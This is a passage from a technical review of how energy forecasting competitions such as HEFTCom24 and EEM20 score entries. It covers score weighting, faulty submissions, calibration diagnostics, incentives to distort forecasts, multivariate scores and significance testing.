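Because each zone's percentage improvement over Vanilla counted equally, small zones had a large effect on the score. In the final round, Dolinský and colleagues reduced the loss for Maine from Vanilla's 29.71 MW to 16.00 MW, a saving of 13.7 MW, or 46%. They saved 21.9 MW for New England as a whole, but that was only 11%, so Maine added four times as much to their score. The weighting made little difference to their overall result, since they beat Vanilla by 14.9% with equal weight on each zone and by 14.0% on the sum of the losses in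 megawatts. A team that was strong in the big zones and weak in the small ones would lose much more from equal weighting.

According to Ziel, the last round counted twice. Dolinský and colleagues' published average of 12.88% counts each round once, and counting the last round twice raises it to 13.17%. A new method's score is comparable with theirs only if both are averaged the same way.

#### EEM20: megawatts, and the best five of six

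EEM20's organisers averaged the loss over the four Swedish regions in megawatts, with no benchmark. They then averaged each team's five lowest task losses. Browell and colleagues published the results of the top three teams, with those of a combination of the forecasts by Teams 20 and 12 that they put together for the paper:

| Forecast | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Best five (official) | All six |
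|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 20 | 59.0 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 42.9 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 47.3 |
| Team 12 | 66.7 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 46.2 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Team 17 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 66.3 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Combination of 20 and 12 | 59.4 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 44.4 | 46.9 |

Recalculating the official scores from the task losses gives the published figures of 44.9 MW for Team 20, 47.9 MW for Team 12 and 51.5 MW for Team 17. Including all six tasks raises every score but doesn't change the order. Team 20's lead over Team 12 grows from 3.0 to 3.8 MW, and Team 12's lead over Team 17 shrinks from 3.6 to 2.9 MW.

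The rule did not change the top rankings, but it tends to drop tasks from the windiest months, when losses in megawatts are highest, whether or not the team forecast them badly. Team 17 dropped Task 6, in which its loss was 18% above Team 20's, but its weakest result by comparison, a loss 26% above Team 20's in Task 3, still counted. The teams' official scores also cover different months, because Teams 20 and 12 both dropped Task 1, the only task Team 17 won.

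Averaging losses in megawatts also favours teams that do well in the large regions. If losses are roughly proportional to capacity, SE2 made up about 35% of the score and SE1 15%. Browell and colleagues, who were Team 12, found that correcting the capacity figures for SE1 cut their loss there by 10%. By this estimate, the correction lowered their final score by about 0.7 MW, and a 10% cut in SE2 would have lowered it by more than twice as much.

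Megawatts are the right unit of loss for an operator who must balance the whole country. For comparing methods, it is better to divide each region's loss by the region's capacity at the time, or by the loss of a common reference method, and to publish the regional figures as well.

#### HEFTCom24: adding up ranks

HEFTCom24's forecasting track scored teams by a plain average over every half-hour. A third prize category combined the forecasting and trading tracks by adding each team's two ranks, and ties went to the team with the better forecasting rank.

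When ranks from two tracks are added together, a third team can decide which of two others finishes ahead, as happened with Rnt and UI BUD. UI BUD came second in forecasting and fourth in trading, for a total of 6. Rnt came third and second, for a total of 5, and so finished ahead. GEB came between them in trading, with revenue of £88.18 million against Rnt's £88.29 million and UI BUD's £88.07 million. If GEB hadn't entered, UI BUD would have been third in trading, both teams would have had a total of 5, and UI BUD would have won the tie.

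Hong's post on GEFCom2014 mentions a general result behind such cases, Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory. It shows that no way of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third. Adding up scores on a common scale avoids this problem, but the organisers then have to decide how many MWh of pinball loss are worth a pound of revenue.

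### What one bad number can do

One faulty 40% quantile in HEFTCom24 raised ProbProfit's average loss from 29.47 MWh to 2,645,715,638.85 MWh. Each team submitted about 38,900 numbers (nine quantiles for each of 48 half-hours a day over 90 days), so the faulty one must have had a loss of about 10¹⁴ MWh. If it was too high, the team had submitted roughly 170 trillion MWh for a portfolio that can produce 1,800 MWh in half an hour.

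Pinball loss has no upper limit, so one huge forecast value can dominate a plain average. Sorting the team's quantiles would have moved the huge value from the 40% level to the 90% level, where each MWh of excess adds 0.1 to the loss instead of 0.6, but the average would still have been about 440 million MWh.

If the organisers had capped forecasts at 1,800 MWh, as they capped bids, the faulty number would have added at most 0.03 MWh to the average. Capping can't make a valid forecast worse, because output always lies between zero and capacity, so moving a quantile from outside that range to its nearest end brings it closer to the outcome. Browell and colleagues report that the winning team, SVK, capped its quantiles at each day's available capacity, as given in the outage notices. That is riskier, because output can exceed the cap if an outage ends early.

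Load has no fixed upper limit, but organisers can set a generous one, such as twice the highest load on record.

Catching mistakes when teams submit is better still, because it gives them a chance to correct their files before the deadline. A submission system can reject any file that has the wrong number of rows or columns (clock changes alter the number of half-hours in a day), contains an entry that is not a number within the permitted range, or has quantiles out of order.

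Some errors pass all of these tests. If a team submits megawatts instead of megawatt-hours per half-hour, its numbers will be twice as large as they should be, but most will still be below 1,800. A warning when a forecast is far from the benchmark's, or from the same team's forecast the day before, would catch many of these errors. It should only be a warning, because the unusual forecast is sometimes correct.

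Organisers should publish whichever rule they choose before the competition starts, because correcting an entry afterwards looks like favouritism even when the correction is sensible. Researchers who use HEFTCom24's archive of submissions will need their own rule, because the faulty number is still in the published results and any average across teams that includes it is meaningless.

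## Checking what the pinball loss does not show

UI BUD came second in HEFTCom24's forecasting track even though its quantiles were consistently too high. A grid operator who relied on its stated probabilities would have expected more power than was produced. The average pinball loss did not show this bias because it combines several qualities of a forecast in one number. It also scores each half-hour separately, so it does not measure how well a forecast captures the relationship between output in one half-hour and the next.

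### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall below its 10% quantile 10% of the time, below its 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted ranges are, measured, for example, by the average distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They advise choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts.

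Calibration isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who gives a wind farm's long-run distribution of output every day is calibrated, but gives the same forecast for a calm day as for a storm. Gneiting and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a number μ, representing the state of the weather, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and the same standard deviation. One forecaster knew μ, and another ignored it and gave the long-run distribution. Both were calibrated, but the first one's 80% interval is 2.6 wide and the second's is 3.6. Their expected CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.80, so a proper score distinguishes them.

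A third forecaster in the simulation, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecasts are always too high, the second's are always too low, and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel so well that the share of outcomes below any quantile is within 0.32 percentage points of the stated probability. Anyone checking calibration should therefore also check it separately in different conditions, such as day and night or calm and windy weather.

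### Drawing and reading the diagrams

A reliability diagram requires only the quantile forecasts and the outcomes. For each quantile level, it plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated forecast lie close to the diagonal. Over HEFTCom24's 4,320 half-hours, for example, about 864 outcomes should have fallen below a perfectly calibrated 20% quantile.

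A probability integral transform (PIT) histogram presents the same information differently. The PIT of an outcome is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to that outcome. On the invented stormy evening at Hornsea 1, the 50% quantile was 540 MW, so an output of 540 MW has a PIT of 50%. Nine quantiles divide the range from 0 to 100% into ten bins, and the histogram counts the outcomes in each. Each bin should hold 10% of the outcomes.

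The table gives the share of outcomes that fall below three forecast quantiles for some common faults, assuming that outcomes and forecasts both follow bell curves.

| Fault | Below 10% quantile | Below 50% quantile | Below 90% quantile | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 90% | Flat |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 69% | 96% | Tallest on the left |
| Too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 31% | 78% | Tallest on the right |
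| Ranges 30% too narrow | 18% | 50% | 82% | Tall at both ends |
| Ranges 40% too wide | 4% | 50% | 96% | Tall in the middle |

Over-forecasting puts the whole line above the diagonal. Ranges that are too narrow put the line above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

In a calm hour, a good forecaster may set the lowest few quantiles to zero. Output can't fall below zero, so counting only outcomes strictly below the quantile makes the forecast look too low. One remedy is to give each zero outcome a random PIT value between 0 and the forecast probability of zero.

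### How much scatter to expect

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast rarely lies exactly on the diagonal. If 720 hourly outcomes were independent, the share below a perfect 10% quantile would typically differ from 10% by about 1.1 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 720). But when a front arrives late, output can stay below the forecast for many hours in a row. If errors come in independent blocks of 12 hours, the month has only 60 independent observations and the typical difference is 3.9 points.

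Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, illustrate the problem with almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm. Their forecast for every hour was the distribution of all the speeds in the record, so it was perfectly calibrated by construction. The PIT values rise and fall with the wind speed, so they stay high or low for hours at a time.

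They add a vertical bar to the diagram at each level, showing where a perfectly reliable forecast could plausibly land. To find the bars, they generate many artificial series that have the same correlation over time as the real PIT values but come from reliable forecasts. In their simulations, these bars were considerably more accurate than bars that assumed independence. Statistical tests of whether a histogram is flat also assume independence. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems under Serial Dependence*, notes that all the tests proposed for ensemble forecasts did so, although the assumption is generally false.

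### HEFTCom24's reliability diagrams

Browell and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for every HEFTCom24 team that submitted on at least half of the days. As with the scores, they separated daytime from the mostly wind-only hours overnight. All of the top five teams except UI BUD were calibrated. UI BUD and a cluster of other teams consistently over-forecast, especially at night. Browell and colleagues suggest that these teams predicted too much wind power, possibly because of the cable fault.

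UI BUD's lead in one half of the day and deficit in the other fit this explanation:

| Team | Daytime loss (MWh) | Overnight loss (MWh) | Overall loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 30.88 | 13.48 | 22.18 |
| UI BUD | 30.60 | 15.74 | 23.18 |
| Rnt | 31.93 | 17.35 | 24.64 |
| GEB | 33.32 | 16.99 | 25.16 |
| BridgeForCast | 33.30 | 17.38 | 25.34 |

UI BUD had the lowest daytime loss of any team, so all of its gap to SVK came from the night hours. The bias may not explain the whole gap, because SVK also used an extra weather ensemble. Someone could test this by correcting UI BUD's archived night-time quantiles each day, using only the outcomes known by then, and rescoring them.

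With only ninety nights, if errors last all night but don't carry over to the next, the share of outcomes below a perfect median could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A cluster of teams above the diagonal isn't much stronger evidence than one team, because they all faced the same weather on the same nights. The cable fault is a physical reason to expect over-forecasting, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

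### Can an entrant gain by giving up calibration?

In their paper on EEM20, Browell and colleagues wrote that an entrant can improve its pinball loss by sacrificing some calibration. They said this might help to win a competition but would be undesirable for anyone using the forecasts, and that no competition had yet been designed to prevent it. They doubted that it had affected EEM20, because the top teams' scores were far apart. The HEFTCom24 paper mentions a similar trade-off between calibration and sharpness when discussing UI BUD.

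The complaint seems to contradict the fact that the pinball loss is a proper scoring rule. A small example helps to separate what is true in it from what isn't. Suppose that output is either 0 or 100 MW with equal chance, plus noise that is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 MW. (A negative reading is the farm drawing power from the grid.) Four forecasters each give a median:

| Median forecast | Share of outcomes below it | Average pinball loss (MW) |
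|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Knows the level, forecasts 5 too high | 75% | 3.125 |
| Knows the level, forecasts 1 too high | 55% | 2.525 |
| Knows the level, no bias | 50% | 2.5 |

The forecast that is always 50 is perfectly calibrated but has by far the highest pinball loss. The forecast that is 5 MW too high is badly calibrated, but its loss is only an eighth as large because it predicts whether output will be high or low. A team with biased forecasts can therefore deserve to finish ahead of one with calibrated forecasts, and UI BUD's second place does not indicate a flaw in the score.

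But the bias didn't help the forecaster who had it. Subtracting 5 MW would have cut the loss from 3.125 to 2.5. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes a way to measure this on real data, by splitting the average loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the loss from always giving the same forecast, based on the overall distribution of outcomes, and here it is 25 MW. Discrimination is how far below this the loss would fall after the best possible correction of the forecast's calibration. Miscalibration is how much that correction would reduce the forecast's loss. For the forecast that is 5 MW too high, the loss is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.625 − 22.5 + 25 = 3.125 MW. For the unbiased forecast, miscalibration is zero and discrimination is the same. None of the three parts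 can be negative, so a forecaster who knows the right correction never does better on average by leaving it out.

A team has to estimate the correction from past data. With only a few weeks of outcomes, the estimate may be so noisy that applying it makes the forecasts worse, and the team might reasonably accept a small bias instead. A team choosing between a sharp, biased model and a vague, calibrated one will also pick the sharp one if it looks only at the pinball loss. In that sense a team can trade calibration for sharpness, but correcting the sharp model would be better still.

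The complaint is strongest about moderate miscalibration, because the pinball loss rises very little in response to it. In the example, being 1 MW too high raises the loss by only 1%. An error in a single outer quantile can raise it even less. Suppose a forecaster knows the level and gives eight of the nine noise quantiles correctly, but puts the 10% quantile at −6 MW instead of −8 MW. Output then falls below that quantile 20% of the time, but the average loss over the nine quantiles rises by only 0.6%. An operator who set reserves by that quantile would run short twice as often as planned. A team trying to win a prize has little reason to fix such a fault, so organisers should publish reliability diagrams with the scores.

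Ranking teams on calibration as well as pinball loss would be a mistake, because a vague forecast can be calibrated, and with limited data a good forecaster's reliability diagram can deviate from the diagonal by chance. Messner and colleagues advise treating calibration as a property that a forecast either has or lacks.

### When only the top places pay

Even a proper scoring rule may not reward honesty when competitors care more about beating the others than about their average score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically report more extreme probabilities than he or she believes, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident.

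Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example that applies directly to median forecasts. Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 MW and three teams know this. If they all forecast 50 MW, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one team switches to 49 MW, it wins outright whenever output is below 49.5 MW, almost half the time. The switch slightly raises its expected loss but greatly improves its chance of winning.

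Andrew Landgraf did this to win a 2017 Kaggle competition on US college basketball. He modelled both the games and what the other entrants would probably submit, then chose the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

In a long energy competition, the gain from biasing a forecast to stand out depends on the number of independent outcomes. Suppose ten teams know the level, as in the earlier example, and would all submit the unbiased median. If one of them instead adds 1 MW throughout, it finishes first only if the noise is high often enough. The chance of that is about 31% over 90 independent outcomes and less than 0.1% over 4,320, compared with 10% if it submits the median. HEFTCom24 had 4,320 half-hours over 90 days, so its number of independent outcomes was between 90 and 4,320. The teams' forecasts also differed, which leaves less to gain from standing out on purpose. A team just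 outside the prizes near the end has the strongest reason to gamble, because it loses little by dropping further.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest joint scoring rules, which are modelled on sharing business between forecasters and encourage them to cooperate. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without any randomness can always make honesty the single best strategy. Roughly, this is because such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can submit endlessly many different numbers, so some changes to a forecast can't affect the outcome. They propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), in which each team's chance of winning is:

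1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the other teams)

Here n is the number of teams, and scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. Each team's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so under a proper score a team maximizes its chance by reporting the forecast it believes. However, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n.

This reward would have been weak in HEFTCom24. With forecasts capped at 1,800 MWh, the largest possible loss averaged over nine quantiles is 900 MWh, so a score could be 1 − loss/900. Among the 24 ranked teams, SVK would have had a 4.2% chance of winning and the last-placed team 4.1%. A second version, I-ELF, holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 4,320 half-hours, SVK could expect about 182 wins and the last-placed team about 176, but luck would typically move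 each total by 13. I-ELF also guarantees honest forecasts only if a forecaster's beliefs about one event don't depend on the others, which isn't true of successive half-hours.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that a competition needs far fewer events to find a good forecaster if it accepts forecasts that are nearly honest. In one version, a lottery picks the winner, and a team's odds grow exponentially with its total score, so a clear leader nearly always wins. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to correlated events. The number of events needed grows with the square of b, the number of events that can strongly influence any one of them. For 24 teams and a 95% chance of choosing one within 0.1 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1, the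 formula requires about 330,000 events if b is 1, and about 760 million if b is 48, the number of half-hours in a day. The formula is a worst-case guarantee for yes-or-no events, so a competition may need far fewer, but the formula gives no assurance for one that lasts three months.

A simple ranking by average loss therefore remains the practical choice. Organisers can reduce the incentive to gamble by running longer competitions and spreading prizes over more places, so that small differences in rank matter less.

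### What hour-by-hour quantiles leave out

Two forecasts can have identical quantiles for every hour and still disagree about how output changes between hours. Suppose a wind farm is equally likely to produce 0 or 100 MW in each of two hours, and its output will be the same in both. Forecast A has this right. Forecast B gives the correct probabilities for each hour but treats the hours as independent, so it gives a 50% chance that output will rise or fall by 100 MW between them. Both forecasts have the same pinball loss, but A is much more useful to an operator who needs to know how fast other power stations must respond.

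Forecasters express dependence by issuing scenarios, each one possible set of output values for all the hours or places being forecast. The two most common scores for scenarios are the energy score and the variogram score.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several hours or places at once. For M scenarios x₁ to x_M and outcome y, Messner and colleagues give it as:

ES = (1/M) Σₘ ‖xₘ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σₘ Σₗ ‖xₘ − xₗ‖

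The double bars mean straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all hours. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome. The second lowers the score according to how spread out the scenarios are, so a forecaster gains nothing by understating real uncertainty.

The variogram score looks at differences between pairs of hours or places:

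VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − average over scenarios of |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ)²

For each pair i and j, the variogram score compares the observed difference with the difference predicted by the scenarios. The user chooses the weights w and the power p, which is often 0.5.

A third forecast, C, shows what each score misses. Its two scenarios, 20 MW in both hours and 120 MW in both, correctly give the hours equal values, but each is 20 MW too high.

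| Forecast | Scenarios (MW in hour 1, hour 2) | Average CRPS per hour | Energy score | Variogram score (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | (0, 0), (100, 100) | 25 | 35.4 | 0 |
| B: hours treated as unrelated | (0, 0), (0, 100), (100, 0), (100, 100) | 25 | 42.7 | 50 |
| C: 20 MW too high | (20, 20), (120, 120) | 35 | 49.5 | 0 |

The CRPS does not detect B's fault, and the variogram score does not detect C's. The energy score detects both, but it is only 21% higher for B than for A, even though B treats two perfectly linked hours as unrelated.

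This weak reaction to dependence is the energy score's best-known drawback. The score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score, but errors in the hourly forecasts tend to dominate it. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeated an earlier simulation by Pinson and Julija Tastu and found the same pattern. In that simulation, the variogram score changed by about 25% when the forecast had the wrong dependence. A score that changes more isn't necessarily better, because it may also vary more from day to day.

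*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) tested this on financial data by checking how often each score identified the model that generated the data. The energy score generally separated models less well than the others. The variogram score with p = 0.5 had the lowest error rate, while with p = 2 it sometimes separated models strongly but often ranked the wrong one higher. Wind power behaves differently from share prices, so the ranking may not carry over exactly, but the study's advice to use several scores still applies.

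Papers disagree about whether the variogram score detects bias. Messner and colleagues say that it doesn't cover calibration at all, while *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) says that it responds to errors in the mean. Both can be right, because the score uses differences between hours. These cancel an error that is the same in every hour, as for C, but not one that is larger at noon than in the morning. For this reason, Messner and colleagues recommend also reporting the CRPS for each hour.

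The weights matter when there are many hours or places. Ten wind farms over 24 hours give 240 values and 28,680 pairs, and most pairs, such as one farm at 2 am and a distant one at 9 pm, are hardly related. These pairs add noise to the score but little information about the forecast. The solar study suggests giving each pair a weight that shrinks as the two values get farther apart in space or time.

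The second term of the energy score compares every scenario with every other, so doubling the number of scenarios makes it take four times as long to compute. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives a faster version that uses each scenario only once in that term. The paper's full version divides by M(M − 1) instead of M², where M is the number of scenarios, because comparing a scenario with itself adds nothing. This raises the second term by 1% with 100 scenarios and by 11% with ten, so energy scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

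Neither score can rank the entrants to GEFCom2014, GEFCom2017, EEM20 or HEFTCom24, because the teams submitted quantiles and not scenarios. A researcher who wants to test scenarios on these datasets has to generate them for the rival methods too. A simpler approach is to compute from each scenario the quantity the user cares about, such as the day's total output or the largest drop within three hours, and score the quantiles of that quantity with the pinball loss. GEFCom2017 tested the dependence between zones in this way by scoring forecasts of the New England total.

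## Judging whether a difference in score is real

Only 0.7% separated GEB and BridgeForCast, fourth and fifth in HEFTCom24's forecasting track, and a few different days could have reversed their order. Anyone who wants to claim that one forecast is better than another has to estimate how much of the gap could be luck. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the measure, and any hours to leave out, before looking at results.
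2. Score every forecast on identical hours. If one forecast is missing for a day, drop that day for all of them.
3. Subtract one forecast's loss from the other's, hour by hour.
4. Estimate how strongly the differences in neighbouring hours are related.
5. Test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain, given that relationship.

Which hours are scored can change a ranking. One team in the 2021 post-COVID load competition had a fault in its first three submissions, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues calculated that it would have come eighth if those days had been excluded for every team. Whether to exclude hours when a wind farm deliberately held back its output depends on the user. A trader still has to trade in those hours, but someone studying how much power the wind could have produced should remove them.

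### Three models, eight days and nine months

The experiment in which Messner and colleagues fitted one regression to a GEFCom2014 wind farm with different losses also shows how a short test can mislead. The three versions minimised squared error, absolute error and the pinball loss for the 30% quantile. After scoring them on the full test of about nine months, Messner and colleagues repeated the scoring on only its first 200 hours. The figures are percentages of the farm's capacity (of capacity squared, for squared error):

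| Model trained on | Squared error, all hours | Squared error, first 200 | Absolute error, all hours | Absolute error, first 200 | Pinball loss, all hours | Pinball loss, first 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 3.14 | 14.27 | 12.93 | 7.27 | 5.87 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 3.68 | 13.54 | 13.97 | 6.61 | 5.87 |
| Pinball loss | 4.63 | 4.55 | 15.29 | 15.97 | 5.67 | 5.35 |

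Over the full test, each model had the best score on its own measure, or tied for it. Over the first 200 hours (just over eight days), the squared-error model also had the lowest absolute error. It beat the absolute-error model by 7% on that measure in those hours, but lost to it by 5% over the full test. A user choosing by absolute error after eight days would have picked the wrong model.

The table also shows why researchers should choose the measure before comparing the models. Otherwise, they could present any of the three models as the best by picking the measure that favours it.

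### Differences and skill scores

Some weeks are hard for every forecaster, so two forecasters' average scores can vary a lot from week to week while the gap between them hardly changes. Messner and colleagues split their test data into ten samples of 400 hours. The three models' squared errors overlapped, because the pinball model's errors in its easier samples were lower than the other models' errors in their harder ones. But on the same hours, the pinball model had a higher squared error than the squared-error model in all ten samples, typically by about 30%.

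A common way to express such a comparison is the skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (average loss of the forecast) / (average loss of the reference)

A skill of 20% means that the loss is a fifth lower than the reference's, so the figure depends heavily on the reference. SVK, the winner of HEFTCom24, had a skill of 59% relative to the organisers' benchmark, which did not account for the cable fault, and 13% relative to quantopia, a stronger entry that the organisers ran for comparison.

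Calculating the skill from the average losses over the whole test is safer than averaging daily skills. On a calm night the reference's loss may be only 0.5 MWh. A forecast with a loss of 5 MWh would then have a skill of −900% for that night, which would outweigh months of good results.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

A skill score gives the size of an improvement but not its uncertainty. The usual test for that is due to Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. It uses the difference in loss between two forecasts in each hour, and divides the average difference by an estimate of its standard error:

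DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)) / N]

Here d̄ is the average difference, N is the number of hours and γ₀ is the variance of the differences. γₖ is the covariance between differences k hours apart, which is large when a forecast that is ahead now is likely to be ahead k hours later. The user picks h, which should be large enough to include all the lags at which the differences are still correlated. If the two methods are equally good and the test is long, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time.

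Suppose that forecast A beats forecast B by 0.4 MW on average over a 720-hour month, and that the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 4 MW. If the hours were independent, the standard error would be 4/√720 = 0.15 MW and DM would be 2.7, which looks convincing. If the correlation between differences falls linearly to zero over 12 hours, the bracket in the formula is 12 times as large. The standard error rises to 0.52 MW and DM falls to 0.8, which is little evidence that A is better.

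Users usually report the result as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. It is not the probability that they are equally good, although Messner and colleagues describe it that way at one point. In their three-model experiment, comparing the squared errors of the squared-error and absolute-error models gave a p-value of 0.98, as expected for two models that tied. The same comparison between the squared-error and pinball models gave about 0.00000001.

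The choice of test affects whether a difference in score appears real. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends one-sided tests, which check whether one named forecast is better than the other. It also describes a version of the test that uses a single loss value per day. This suits day-ahead competitions, because a team submits a whole day at once and one mistake can affect every hour. The daily values still need a check for correlation from one day to the next.

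The test also requires the loss differences to be stationary, meaning that their average, their variability and the relationship between neighbouring values stay the same throughout. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) checks this with the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which tests whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed level. In EEM20, loss differences measured in megawatts for the fast-growing region SE1 would probably have increased over the year. Dividing by capacity removes most of that problem. Plotting the differences over time also helps, since a formal test can miss a sudden jump.

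Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. A single test on the pooled data avoids this, but its standard error must account for neighbouring stations and horizons sharing the same weather. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026), a study of South African stations, ran the Diebold-Mariano test separately at ten forecast horizons and then once on all the stations and horizons together.

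### Resampling hours and resampling days

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws N hours at random from a test of N hours, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference or the skill score. It does this several hundred times, and the spread of the results indicates how much the score depends on which hours happened to be in the test. Both forecasts must use the same drawn hours each time, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

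An ordinary bootstrap treats the hours as independent, the same mistake that makes the bars on a reliability diagram too short. It mixes the hours of each bad spell with hours from other days, so the resampled averages vary less than real monthly averages would. If the scores came in independent 12-hour spells, the bootstrap would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.5.

A block bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive hours instead, which keeps each bad spell together. The blocks have to be longer than the typical spell. Messner and colleagues found that the correlation in their wind power series was very low beyond one day, so 24 hours is a reasonable start. Longer blocks are safer when a weather pattern or an unnoticed fault can favour one forecast for a week, but three months contain only about 13 weekly blocks, which give a rough estimate.

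### How long a trial needs to be

Messner and colleagues also simulated a trial of the kind a wind farm owner might run before changing forecasting systems. The new model used wind direction as well as speed. In a test on the first year of the GEFCom2014 data it had a mean absolute error of 13.3% of capacity, against 13.6% for the old model, with a p-value of 0.002. They then compared the two models week by week on later data:

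| Weeks of data | Improvement in absolute error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2% | 0.850 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.149 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.183 |
| 15 | 3.1% | 0.005 |
| 30 | 1.9% | 0.027 |
| 45 | 2.4% | 0.002 |

The Diebold-Mariano test did not support the bootstrap's suggestion that the trial might become conclusive from about week 10. The bootstrap had ignored the correlation between hours. Although the data doubled between weeks 15 and 30, the p-value rose because the old model did better in several of the later weeks. In week 23 the new model's error was 16% higher.

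Such a trial takes so long because the gain varies a lot from week to week. Over the first 30 weeks the new model was better in 17, worse in eight and level in five. Its average gain was 0.23% of capacity, but the weekly gain had a standard deviation of 0.66%. If the weeks are independent, a repeat of the trial would have only about an 18% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05 after two months, 24% after three months and 72% after a year. It was therefore lucky that the real trial gave a clear answer by week 15.

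Checking the results every week and stopping at the first significant one makes a false positive even more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks, two equally good models would produce a "significant" difference at some point about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Early stopping also exaggerates the gain, since the trial stops when one model is doing unusually well. The user should set the end date in advance.

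IEA Wind's *Execution of Benchmarks and Trials* (2022) is a guide for companies that compare forecasting services before buying one. According to Messner and colleagues, IEA Wind recommends running a trial for at least three months and ideally a year. HEFTCom24's 90 days just about meet the minimum. A single two-month EEM20 task is too short, though the six tasks together cover a year. Even a year-long trial has a fair chance of missing a 2% gain.

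Repeating a test on a separate period is another way to check a result. Pu and colleagues, who were team GEB, compared a wind model based on both of HEFTCom24's weather sources with one based only on the German weather service's forecasts. Using both sources cut the pinball loss by 6.3% in both February to July 2023 and the competition period. The agreement is good evidence of a real gain, even though they reported no significance test. For solar power, the differences were too small to support any conclusion. Using both sources cut the pinball loss by 0.1% and 0.4%, and made the CRPS very slightly worse in 2023.

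### Tests on competition entries

Farrokhabadi and colleagues, who organised the post-COVID load competition, published the most thorough tests of entrants. The scored period lasted 30 days. They ran a block bootstrap with 24-hour blocks and 500 samples, a Diebold-Mariano test for each pair among the top ten and the benchmark, and a test of whether several forecasts are equally accurate.

According to the leaderboard on the competition's web page, Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the winners had an average error of 10,844 kW, 8.5% lower than the second-place team's 11,849 kW. The tests supported that lead but did not distinguish between the teams from second to fifth, whose errors were within 4% of each other.

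In the bootstrap, the top nine teams all beat the benchmark, but the test for several forecasts grouped the teams ranked sixth to tenth with the benchmark as equally accurate. That test used only 30 days of data, so it may have been unable to detect the difference. Sources also disagree about first place. Ziel (2022), in a footnote to *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation*, wrote that the organisers' test had found no significant difference among the top three, one of whom was Ziel. The organisers' published paper gives its results for each pair and is the better source, but the footnote may refer to an earlier test with different settings. If so, the significance of the winner's lead may depend on the choice of test.

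EEM20's published results allow a rough test that treats each two-month task as one block. A paired t-test on the six differences between Team 20 and Team 12 gives a p-value of 0.03. Team 12's lead over Team 17 was much less steady, ranging from 9.5 MW worse in one task to 7.7 MW better in another. The p-value for that lead is 0.30, so second and third place could well have been reversed in another year. Six values are too few for precise p-values, and a test on the daily losses would be better.

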